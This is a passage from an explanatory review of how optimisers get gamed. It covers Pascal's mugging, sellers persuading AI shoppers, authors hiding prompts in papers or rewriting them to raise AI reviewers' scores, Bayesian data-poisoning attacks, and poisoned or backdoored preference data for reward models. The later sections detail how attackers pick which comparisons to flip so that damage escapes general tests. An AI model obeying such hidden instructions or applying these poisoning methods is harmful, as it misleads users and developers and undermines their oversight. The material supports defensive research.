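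Applicants' attempts to raise their scores can help the chooser if real improvement is the cheapest way to do it. If the foundation checked every anecdote and this raised the consultant's price to £1,300 a point, the charity with a score of 45 would train its tutors instead. But *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) shows that no rule will get applicants to put in the effort the chooser wants if they can score higher by moving that effort to something else.

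To reward improvement, the chooser must also know which features cause good results. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Past data may show that books and good marks go together without showing whether the books cause the good marks.

Applicants can help to solve that problem by gaming the rule. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a chooser who starts out not knowing which features matter. When the chooser rewards a feature, applicants change it, and the chooser can see whether their results change too. If parents buy hundreds of books and their children do no better, the school learns to stop counting books. This works only if the chooser sees the results and can revise the rule, so it suits yearly grants better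 than a one-off theatre renovation.

### Failures among several optimisers

The strategic classification model has one chooser, and its applicants don't affect each other. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five ways in which optimisation can go wrong when several agents act on the same system:

| Failure | What happens | Needs a deliberate adversary? |
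|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push the system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee | No |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by spending their budgets on outbidding one another | No |
| Adversarial misalignment | An opponent picks out cases that the victim judges badly | Yes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Yes |
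| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the computer system the victim runs on and changes its goal, data or output | Yes |

One of Manheim's toy models of accidental steering has a hidden threshold. Each agent adds an amount to a shared total but sees only its own contribution. The total benefits everyone up to a limit T and harms everyone above it. With T = 10, ten agents who each add 1 produce a result of +10, but an eleventh turns this into −11. A council that scored housing schemes one at a time could make the same mistake by approving eleven schemes that are each good alone but together overload the roads. In Manheim's real example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

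In a toy model of adversarial misalignment, the victim wants a large x but sees only a noisy measurement of it. The opponent wants a small x and knows which options have the noisiest measurements. It favours those options, so the victim's highest measurement is mostly due to luck. Such an opponent would deliberately supply options like the five bad actions in Yudkowsky's example.

These models show that the failures are possible, and Manheim's examples from finance and electricity markets show that some have happened. Neither shows how common the failures are. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wanted the list of failures to be exhaustive but was unsure that it was.

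Some cases fall between accident and deliberate attack. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a shopping platform and its sellers, who each learn by trial and error what makes money. Many AI shoppers favour products near the top of a list. The platform learns to put high-bidding sellers there, and the sellers learn to write listings that appeal to the AI shoppers. Together they exploit the customer without any agreement, and the platform doesn't need to understand why its ranking makes money.

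### Pascal's mugging

A proposer can also win by promising more. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. He is protected from the larger offer because a bigger promise is less likely to come true.

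The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only after hearing this does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so his expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

He hands over the wallet.

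The mugger designed the offer around Pascal's estimate. Once Pascal had given the same probability to promises of every size, the mugger could find one large enough to outweigh his wallet. Let p(V) be the probability that the mugger will deliver a reward worth V. Pascal is safe if V × p(V) always stays below the value of his wallet. If p(V) shrinks in proportion to 1/V², large promises are worth very little, but if it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√V, the product grows without limit and the mugger can always win. The earlier attack through a very improbable value hypothesis works the same way, except that it exploits uncertainty about values, while Pascal is unsure about a fact.

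One reply is to limit utility. If no outcome could be worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days to Pascal, a promise with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept would never be worth more than his wallet. But an agent close to its limit cares little about further gains. If saving a million people brings an agent to 99% of its limit, it would rather save those million for certain than take a 98% chance of saving a billion. A limit also leaves room for smaller swindles. With a limit of 1,000 days, a promise that Pascal thought had a 1% chance of being kept could still be worth ten times his wallet.

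Another reply is to give large claims a lower prior probability. In the original version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people. Robin Hanson suggested making the prior probability that you can affect N people inversely proportional to N, which the reference entry *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Doubling the number of people then halves the probability, so the expected stakes no longer grow with N. This reply fits Yudkowsky's version better than Bostrom's, because in Bostrom's all the happy days go to one person, Pascal.

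Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out claims that are probable enough to act on. If someone really could prevent a disaster affecting eight billion people, their claim would start with odds of about eight billion to one against it, and ordinary evidence might never overcome those odds. Both replies therefore protect the agent from muggers but also make it respond less to real opportunities of the same size.

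### Selling to AI shoppers

AI evaluators now face proposers who tailor options to them, mostly by much more ordinary means. A proposer can try persuasion, which exploits the value estimate by presenting an option so that the evaluator rates it higher. It can also put an instruction in the text, which bypasses the estimate if the evaluator obeys.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store in which an AI shopper chose one of eight products. A second model, acting for one of the sellers, saw how often the shopper had bought each product and then rewrote that seller's product description. It was told not to invent features. The shopper made 200 choices before the change and 200 after, with the products in the same positions. Averaged over eight kinds of product, the seller's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet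 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the tests the rewrite made no significant difference, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. Each seller had only one try, so repeated attempts might produce larger gains.

These figures don't show how much worse a deal the shopper would accept. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines. The table gives the extra price that each sentence was worth for headphones:

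| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 22.3% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

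Some of these responses may be sensible, since a true claim about popularity or expert approval is evidence of quality. The response in the last row is harder to defend, because both product descriptions stated the same fact. The rival product's description said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, but GPT-4o still chose the favourably worded product until it cost 22% more.

Counting wins at equal prices would have hidden much of this. GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time and the one with the favourable return rate 72% of the time, yet the sentence about the return rate was worth about fourteen times as much. The premiums also depend on each model's price sensitivity, so they can't be used to rank the models by gullibility. GPT-4o is an old model, and a choice between two products is much simpler than real shopping.

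Sellers can also change the offer itself, as the gardening firm did with its yearly fee. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated 30 car-rental markets in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Half the renters had an assistant, which could cancel an optional extra that the seller had ticked in advance. When the sellers kept their terms fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per day. When the sellers could adapt, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without assistants paid about the same as before. A test against fixed sellers would have overstated the lasting benefit by more than half.

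### Writing for AI reviewers

The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). King and Worthington also found AI reviews better than expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. But as with reward models, doing well on ordinary papers doesn't guarantee that an AI reviewer will resist authors who have practised on it.

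*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of practice. Its system read an AI reviewer's comments, revised the paper, asked for new reviews, and kept only the changes that helped, for up to eight rounds. It could reframe the abstract, related work and discussion, but could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. Across three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point. Changing how a paper presented its place in the field helped much more than ordinary polishing, which may deserve a slightly better review because it makes the paper clearer. Drawing attention to strengths reliably helped, while attempts to answer criticism often backfired.

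Changing only the abstract can be enough to raise an AI reviewer's score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, about 3.5% of the text. They tried three styles, one of which exaggerated the paper's contribution. For about 38% of papers, at least one style raised the score by a statistically significant amount. Three tries at a 5% test could succeed by luck for up to about 14% of papers, so part of that figure may be chance. The successful rewrites added 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Yang and colleagues' attack was considerably stronger, since their average includes failed attempts and these figures don't.

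Simpler rewriting also works to some extent. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers in a single pass, and more scores rose than fell with each of three reviewer models. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to try to break the reviewer's safeguards, so the totals don't measure persuasion alone.

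Li and colleagues' attack took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper, whereas a new experiment can take months. In the foundation's terms, gaming takes far less effort than improvement. A conference could raise its acceptance threshold to compensate, but the attacks help some papers much more than others. Honest authors would then lose places to attackers whose papers happened to gain the most.

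### Instructions hidden in the text

An author can also hide a command to the AI reviewer, for example in white text on a white page. The results of such attacks vary widely. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added an instruction to write a positive review to 1,441 papers. The average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and the reviews discussed almost the same strengths and weaknesses as before. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with very simple instructions. However, many of the models Keuper tested recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without the instructions, which leaves little room to measure an effect.

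Hidden commands are easier to forbid than persuasion. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, treats hidden instructions as research misconduct under its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). A conference can also search for invisible text, and a well-designed reviewer would treat everything in a paper as material to judge, not as an order. Neither measure would stop Yang and colleagues' edits, which are visible and break no current conference rule.

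People have also used hidden instructions outside experiments. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that published papers contained prompts addressed to AI reviewers. Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted such a prompt (Tomorrow's Publisher, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, 2026). In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings, then hid more after being caught. These cases don't show that the hidden instructions changed a decision.

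## How can altered data flip a Bayesian decision?

Someone who can alter an agent's data can change its posterior, which sellers and authors who tailor their offers leave alone. An agent that updates exactly by Bayes' rule takes its records as given, so it will follow altered data as faithfully as the originals. The gardening firm used a forged note, but deleting or copying a few genuine records can be enough.

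### The weighted posterior

To describe such an attack, give each observation xᵢ a weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 keeps it, and 2 makes it appear twice. The probability of a hypothesis θ is then proportional to

prior(θ) × P(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × P(xₙ | θ)^wₙ.

With every weight at 1, this is the ordinary posterior. The garden assistant had one observation, the patch of nettles, which is three times as likely if the owner wants wildlife. Its two best options score as follows:

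| Weight of the nettle observation | Probability of tidiness | Mow only the paths | Leave the garden alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.50 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 (kept) | 0.25 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2 (copied) | 0.10 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Entering the same sighting twice changes the decision, because the assistant treats the copy as a second, independent sighting.

With thousands of records, an attacker needs to know which ones matter most. Suppose the weight of observation i rises slightly. Hypotheses that give the observation a higher log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability) than the posterior average gain probability, and the others lose it. Each hypothesis gains or loses in proportion to its distance from that average. For any quantity h(θ), the posterior mean therefore changes at the rate

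d E[h] / d wᵢ = Cov( h(θ), log P(xᵢ | θ) ),

where the covariance is taken over the posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, prove this identity and build their attacks on it. The result is older than its use in attacks. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, trace it to statistical work of the 1980s and 1990s.

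An attacker who wants to lower a quantity should therefore delete the observations that fit best with hypotheses on which it is high, or copy those that fit best with hypotheses on which it is low. In the garden, let h be the lead of mowing the paths over leaving everything alone, which is 8 if the owner wants tidiness and −2 if the owner wants wildlife. The covariance of h with the log-likelihood of the nettles is −2.06, so copying the nettle sighting should cut the expected lead from 0.5 to about −1.6. It actually falls to −1.0, because the identity gives the exact slope only at the current weights and the slope changes as the weights do. The better attacks therefore recompute the slope as they go.

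### From a whole posterior to one decision

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) first turned the choice of weights into an attack in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*. Their attacker specifies the full posterior it wants the victim to have, then searches for a limited number of deletions and copies that bring the real posterior close to it. The attacker needs only samples from the posterior, not a formula for it, so the method applies to most Bayesian models used in practice.

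One test used a model of house prices fitted to 404 records. Changing 30 records, about 7% of the data, cut the estimated effect of the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, while most of the other estimates stayed roughly the same. The attack mainly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, as one would expect from the identity.

Another test used a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,560 records. In the original data, the estimated effect of access to credit on profits was −4.71, with a 95% credible interval (a range holding 95% of the posterior probability) that included zero. After 20 deletions and copies, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. This change would give a policymaker who had seen no case for expanding the scheme a reason to expand it.

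An attacker who only wants to flip a decision makes the job harder by targeting a whole posterior. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, had already found a single record in the microcredit trial whose removal reverses the sign of the estimated effect. When Carreau and colleagues allowed their attacker one deletion and gave it a moderate target, it did not delete that record, because doing so would have moved the estimated effect in the right direction but pushed the estimated noise too far from the target. It deleted a different record, which moved the effect only from −4.71 to −3.67.

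A decision depends on much less. Suppose an agent chooses between options a and b, and the attacker wants b. All that matters is the sign of the expected gap,

E[ U(a, θ) − U(b, θ) ].

The gap between options a and b is a's estimated expected utility minus b's. The agent chooses a if the gap is positive and b if it is negative. To make the agent choose b from K options, the attacker has to make the gap between each of the other K − 1 options and b negative, but doesn't have to control the rest of the posterior. Each gap is a posterior mean, so the covariance identity shows which records to change. Of the attacks in this literature, this one is the closest to an attack on an expected-utility estimate, because it targets the difference between two such estimates.

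In a simulation by Naveiro and colleagues, an attacker facing correlated predictors could move one coefficient further when it was free to disturb the rest of the posterior. They fitted a model with two such predictors to 200 records and tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0, using up to 100 deletions and copies of records. An attacker that cared only about this coefficient reached 0, but also moved the other from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attacker that also tried to preserve the rest of the posterior only got the first coefficient down to 0.5. When the predictors were nearly unrelated, the two attackers did equally well, because moving one coefficient then hardly changed the other.

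The same method can target the agent's uncertainty. In a variant of the simulation, 100 changes, or half the data, raised the variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to as much as 0.28, while its mean stayed within about 0.15 of the original. An attack this large shows what is possible more than what is likely.

### Seven homes in Minnesota

Naveiro and colleagues' main example is a decision about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. A regulator has measurements from 919 homes in the 85 counties of Minnesota and must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to lower its radon. The work costs 2,000. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of air, up to 50,000.

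The regulator's model estimates each county's radon level but pulls the estimate towards the level that the county's uranium and the other counties' data would predict. This partial pooling makes estimates more reliable for counties with few measurements. With the original data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator should order the work.

The attacker might be a developer who wants to keep the regulator from acting. To make the attack harder to notice, Naveiro and colleagues let the developer delete only homes outside Lake County from the data. Deleting seven homes, or 0.76% of the data, lowers the expected health cost to about 1,976, which is below 2,000, so the regulator does nothing. Expected radon falls from roughly 3.1 units to 2.8, crossing the equivalent threshold of about 2.9.

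The deletions change estimates that the counties share. Most of the fall in expected cost, about 173, comes from a lower predicted level for Lake County. Another 46 comes from a smaller estimate of how much homes vary. Because the model uses the logarithm of radon, a narrower spread lowers the high predictions more than it raises the low ones, which reduces the average cost. The seven deleted homes were in five counties, and the two in Carver County had low radon. Removing those two raised Carver's expected cost but probably helped the attacker by making homes look more alike. A regulator who checked only for missing high readings could overlook them.

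Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close. Six deletions brought the gap to 0.0, and the seventh flipped the decision. The narrow margin also limits the damage. According to the original posterior, doing nothing in this home costs only 188 more than doing the work, while the developer may save the full 2,000. An attacker would have to close a much wider gap to cause the regulator a large expected loss on one home.

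### Soil along the Meuse

The second real example has no explicit decision, but it shows how hard it can be to guess which records matter. A regulator has 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse and wants to know whether frequently flooded land contains more zinc. The model accounts for distance from the river, elevation, organic matter, and similarity between neighbouring sites. The estimated effect of frequent flooding is 0.42, with a credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deletes 20 samples, the estimate falls to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. A regulator who had planned to restrict building on flood-prone land would have little evidence left to support the restriction.

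For comparison, Naveiro and colleagues ranked the samples by how strongly each one, on its own, supported a flooding effect, and deleted the top 20. The middle of the posterior fell only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of the 20 samples the attacker deleted were on that list. The other 12 mattered because of how they combined with the remaining samples and the other variables, so someone checking the gaps in the data might not see a pattern.

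This attack removed 13% of the samples. If the original number was on record, a careful owner would probably notice. The attack also came from one of the most effective runs, although the two best methods got close to zero on average with the same number of deletions.

### What the attacker has to know

Naveiro and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also alter the data before the agent sees them. Carreau and colleagues tested an attacker with partial knowledge by designing attacks on the house-price model under the wrong prior. An attack designed with the right prior cut the rooms coefficient of one model from 3.15 to 0.61, and one designed with a quite different prior still cut it to 0.75. When there is plenty of data, the likelihood matters much more than the prior, so an attacker can still succeed after guessing the prior.

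Every record that survives a deletion attack is genuine, so digital signatures that would expose a forged record would not reveal the deletions. Numbering the records in sequence would help. Copied records are easier to detect than missing ones, but Carreau and colleagues point out that real data sets often contain legitimate duplicates, and an attacker does not need to copy records.

### How few records support a conclusion

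Statisticians had reasons to study dropped data before anyone treated it as an attack. People refuse to answer surveys, field workers lose forms, and the next population always differs somewhat from the one studied. Broderick and colleagues therefore look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that checking every way to drop 0.1% of the microcredit trial's records would take about 10⁴⁸ years. The practical method computes each record's influence once, sorts the records, and adds up the largest influences that work against the conclusion. For a Bayesian model, the influence on a posterior mean is the covariance in the identity above. Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that their simplest attack, which only deletes records, is essentially this check used maliciously.

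The owner of the data can also use this method. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to a Bayesian analysis of the microcredit trial and found that dropping at most 0.1% of the records, or 16 households, reverses the sign of the estimate. In a study of drought and tree deaths across Europe, dropping 0.22% of the 87,390 observations also reversed the sign, although the original credible interval excluded zero by a wide margin.

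Large data sets are therefore not safe merely because they are large. Nguyen and colleagues work through the case of estimating an average with normally distributed noise and a flat prior, where the influence of a record x is

(x − mean of the data) / N.

As N grows, each record affects the estimate less, but 1% of the data contains more records. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top 1% of records lie on average 2.67σ above the mean, so removing them lowers the estimate by about 0.027σ for any N. The posterior standard deviation shrinks as σ/√N. With a million records it is 0.001σ, so the attacker can move the estimate by 27 posterior standard deviations. A narrow credible interval doesn't rule out a shift this large, because it accounts only for chance variation and not for the deliberate selection of records.

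A strong signal relative to the noise in individual records protects a conclusion. Broderick and colleagues show that sensitivity can arise even when the model is exactly right, but they also found results in economics that survive the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Carreau and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated attacks that changed ten of 100 records. The attacks had almost no effect when there was very little noise, but they cut a slope from 0.3 to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

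The check has two weaknesses as a defence. First, its predictions are less accurate for complicated models. For the tree deaths, it predicted that dropping 0.17% of the records would reverse the sign, but a rerun without those records did not confirm this. The owner should therefore rerun the analysis without the suspect records. Second, a rerun can prove that the conclusion is fragile but not that it is robust, because some other small subset might still reverse it.

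The check's other weakness is that it measures how vulnerable a decision is to altered data and doesn't detect tampering. The radon attacker left a gap of only −24, so a check on the altered data would probably still have flagged the decision as close. An attacker who could delete more homes could make the wrong decision look clearly better. Developers usually train reward models by maximum likelihood, and in principle the same calculation applies to those fits, so the owner of a preference dataset could use it to find which comparisons a score depends on.

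### Would robust Bayesian methods help?

A common way to protect a Bayesian model from bad records is to replace the normal distribution in its likelihood with a heavy-tailed one, such as Student's t, which makes extreme values less surprising. Small changes in the estimate then hardly affect the log-likelihood of a distant record, so that log-likelihood has a small covariance with the estimate. Under a normal likelihood, a record's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate.

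The identity shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose a large sample comes from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, and the prior on its centre is flat. A record 10 units above the centre has an influence of 10/N under a normal likelihood but only about 0.7/N under the t likelihood. A record 2 units above has an influence of 2/N under the normal and 1.75/N under the t. An attacker facing the t likelihood would therefore leave the extreme records alone and delete moderately high ones. Removing the most influential 1% moves the estimate by about 0.05 under the normal likelihood and 0.02 under the t. The shift is smaller under the t likelihood, but it still doesn't shrink as the data set grows.

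A heavy-tailed likelihood should therefore help most against a few extreme forgeries and least against careful deletion of ordinary records. Neither Naveiro and colleagues nor Carreau and colleagues tested one, so how much it helps in realistic models is uncertain. Broderick and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a study of cash transfers, where trimming outliers from the outcome data did not necessarily make the conclusions less sensitive to dropped records.

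A strong prior also resists altered data. Carreau and colleagues attacked the rooms coefficient under four priors, with 30 changes and an attacker who knew the prior each time:

| Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe, which pulls small effects towards zero | 3.21 | 0.74 |
| Vague | 3.15 | 0.61 |
| Centred on 3, variance 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.67 |
| Centred on 3, variance 0.01 | 3.10 | 1.38 |

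Only the last prior made much difference, and it was centred close to the answer that the clean data gave. An equally strong prior centred on a wrong answer would reduce the influence of accurate data just as much. Some statisticians instead give every record the same weight below one, to guard against misspecified models. With a flat prior, this widens the posterior for an average but doesn't change its mean, so deleting records moves the mean exactly as far as it would at full weight.

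None of these methods lets the agent infer that records are missing. To infer this, the agent needs a likelihood that includes someone removing records. Naveiro and colleagues cite Bayesian defences that model the attacker, but these cover only inputs altered at prediction time.

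## What does poisoned preference data do to a reward model?

Poisoned preference data can make a reward model favour bad answers on one subject, or only when a hidden signal is present, while its scores on ordinary tests hardly change. The attacks on Bayesian decisions deleted or copied whole records. With preference data, an attacker can also swap the winner and loser of a comparison.

### Who can reach the comparisons

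Developers get comparisons from paid annotators, their own users, open datasets and other models. An outsider can influence all four to some degree.

The simplest way for an adversary to poison preference data is to become an annotator. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), crowdsourcing platforms test annotators on questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each person. These checks should catch careless work, but someone who lies about only one subject could still pass.

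Anyone who uses a chatbot can vote on its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote, and who upvotes false answers when they appear. A few hundred of these interactions could teach a model invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news. To find an upper limit, the researchers also put poisoned examples directly into the training data, where they made up 200 of the 2,000 examples (10%). The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A single user would supply a far smaller share of a large company's data than 10%.

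Some developers limit the influence of user votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, describes an attempt to predict which answers users would give a thumbs-up. The predictions favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and favoured flattery at the end of a conversation. The developers therefore used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, which also leaves a dishonest voter less influence.

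Comparisons written by a model can still depend on users. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise what each user in a set of real conversations seemed to want and, in one version, to write the preferred answers too. An attacker can also poison the data through the training software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses them, so a developer who collected clean data would still train on poisoned data.

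### Flips, deletions and additions

Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 comparisons of answers to health questions. In 40 of them, the answers are equally good except that one warns against taking two medicines together. People preferred the answer with the warning 35 times and the other answer five times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the weight that best fits these choices is ln(35/5), so a warning adds 1.95 points to an answer's score. An attacker can reverse this in several ways:

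| Change to the data | Warning preferred | Warning rejected | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 5 | 1.95 |
| 31 comparisons deleted | 4 | 5 | −0.22 |
| 31 comparisons added | 35 | 36 | −0.03 |
| 16 comparisons flipped | 19 | 21 | −0.10 |
| 30 comparisons flipped | 5 | 35 | −1.95 |

Flipping a preference has the same effect as a deletion plus an addition, so about half as many changes are needed. Sixteen flips, or 0.16% of the data, make the reward model penalise warnings, and thirty make it penalise them as strongly as it used to reward them.

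Average accuracy hardly changes. If the model is right about 75% of the other comparisons, thirty flips lower its accuracy on an unpoisoned test set with the same mix of comparisons from 75.05% to 74.75%. The adversary must choose which comparisons to flip, because thirty random flips would miss all 40 relevant ones about 89% of the time.

Averaging over a posterior would not help here. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the weight is about 0.48 both before and after the thirty flips, so a Bayesian reward model's posterior would be as narrow around the wrong value as it had been around the right one. The members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons would all learn the same mistake, so their estimates would agree.

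Attackers who add comparisons can write the text themselves and don't need access to existing records, but honest data can outweigh what they add. If the example had ten times as much data, they would need 301 additions. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studied this kind of attack in theory. It showed that the number of additions needed to impose a chosen behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

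An attacker can get around this limit with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which is a pattern in the prompt that switches on the attacker's behaviour. The model behaves normally without it. If honest prompts never contain the pattern, honest comparisons don't counteract the poisoned ones, however large the dataset. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. General damage shows up on any clean test set, but a developer can find a trigger only by happening to test it or something similar.

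### The first demonstrations

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. The model trained on the poisoned data wrote the longer answer in 73% of comparisons with a clean model, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. In a version with a trigger, the model's answers were longer for 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

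*Best-of-Venom* (2024) added new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. Attempts to detect the poisoned comparisons failed, but using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested attacks that insert chosen content, such as a brand name, and attacks that damage one quality, such as helpfulness. The effect had a log-linear relation to the share of poisoned data, and models often responded to variations of the trigger absent from their training data, according to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025).

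### Choosing which comparisons to flip

A newer experiment comes close to the medicine example. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find 32 features related to safety. They then flipped the comparisons in which these features most favoured the chosen answer. For comparison, they also flipped comparisons at random and those with the largest gaps in reward. These are the results for the smaller model, with 1 billion parameters:

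| Flips | Safety score, 0.5% flipped | Safety score, 5% flipped | Chat score, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Without any flips, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. Flipping about 500 well-chosen comparisons cut the safety score by nine points but left the chat score almost unchanged, so a developer who tracked only general chat quality would have missed the damage. Some scores rose slightly after random flips, so differences of one or two points may be noise, but the falls in safety are much larger.

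### Poisoning through honest annotators

An attacker may not need to control any labels. Duan, Yao and colleagues studied an attack on image generators in which the attacker can only submit pairs of pictures for other people to compare. One picture in each pair looked good to people, but the reward model's image encoder represented it much like a picture of a concept the attacker had chosen, such as a bald man. Honest annotators preferred that picture for its quality, so the reward model learned to reward the attacker's concept.

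Researchers tested whether poisoned pairs, making up 2% of a preference dataset based on about 45,000 comparisons, could make an ordinary word in a prompt produce an object, style or trait that the user had not asked for. They tried six such goals on two image generators with two training methods, for 24 cases in total. In 22 of them, the unrequested concept appeared in 41% to 97% of pictures, compared with at most 27% before poisoning. Picture quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

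In a small blind study, annotators chose the altered picture over a deliberately worse one in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the image network, which an attacker could realistically have when developers build on a public one.

### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO still gives every answer an implicit score:

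β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model),

where β again sets the pull towards the starting model. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry loss. If an attacker swaps the winner and the loser, training raises the probability of the worse answer directly, without a reward model in between. In Duan, Yao and colleagues' experiments, DPO was about as vulnerable as training with a poisoned reward model.

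Yang, Xu and Lai worked out the effect of each flip for a simple class of models in which an answer's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the difference in features between the recorded winner and loser, and let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded result. The comparison pushes the weights by

β(1 − p)v,

and after a flip it pushes them by

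−βpv.

The flip changes the push by −βv regardless of p, so an attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. A similar identity holds for a reward model that scores fixed features. In a large network whose features change during training, the effect of a flip generally changes too.

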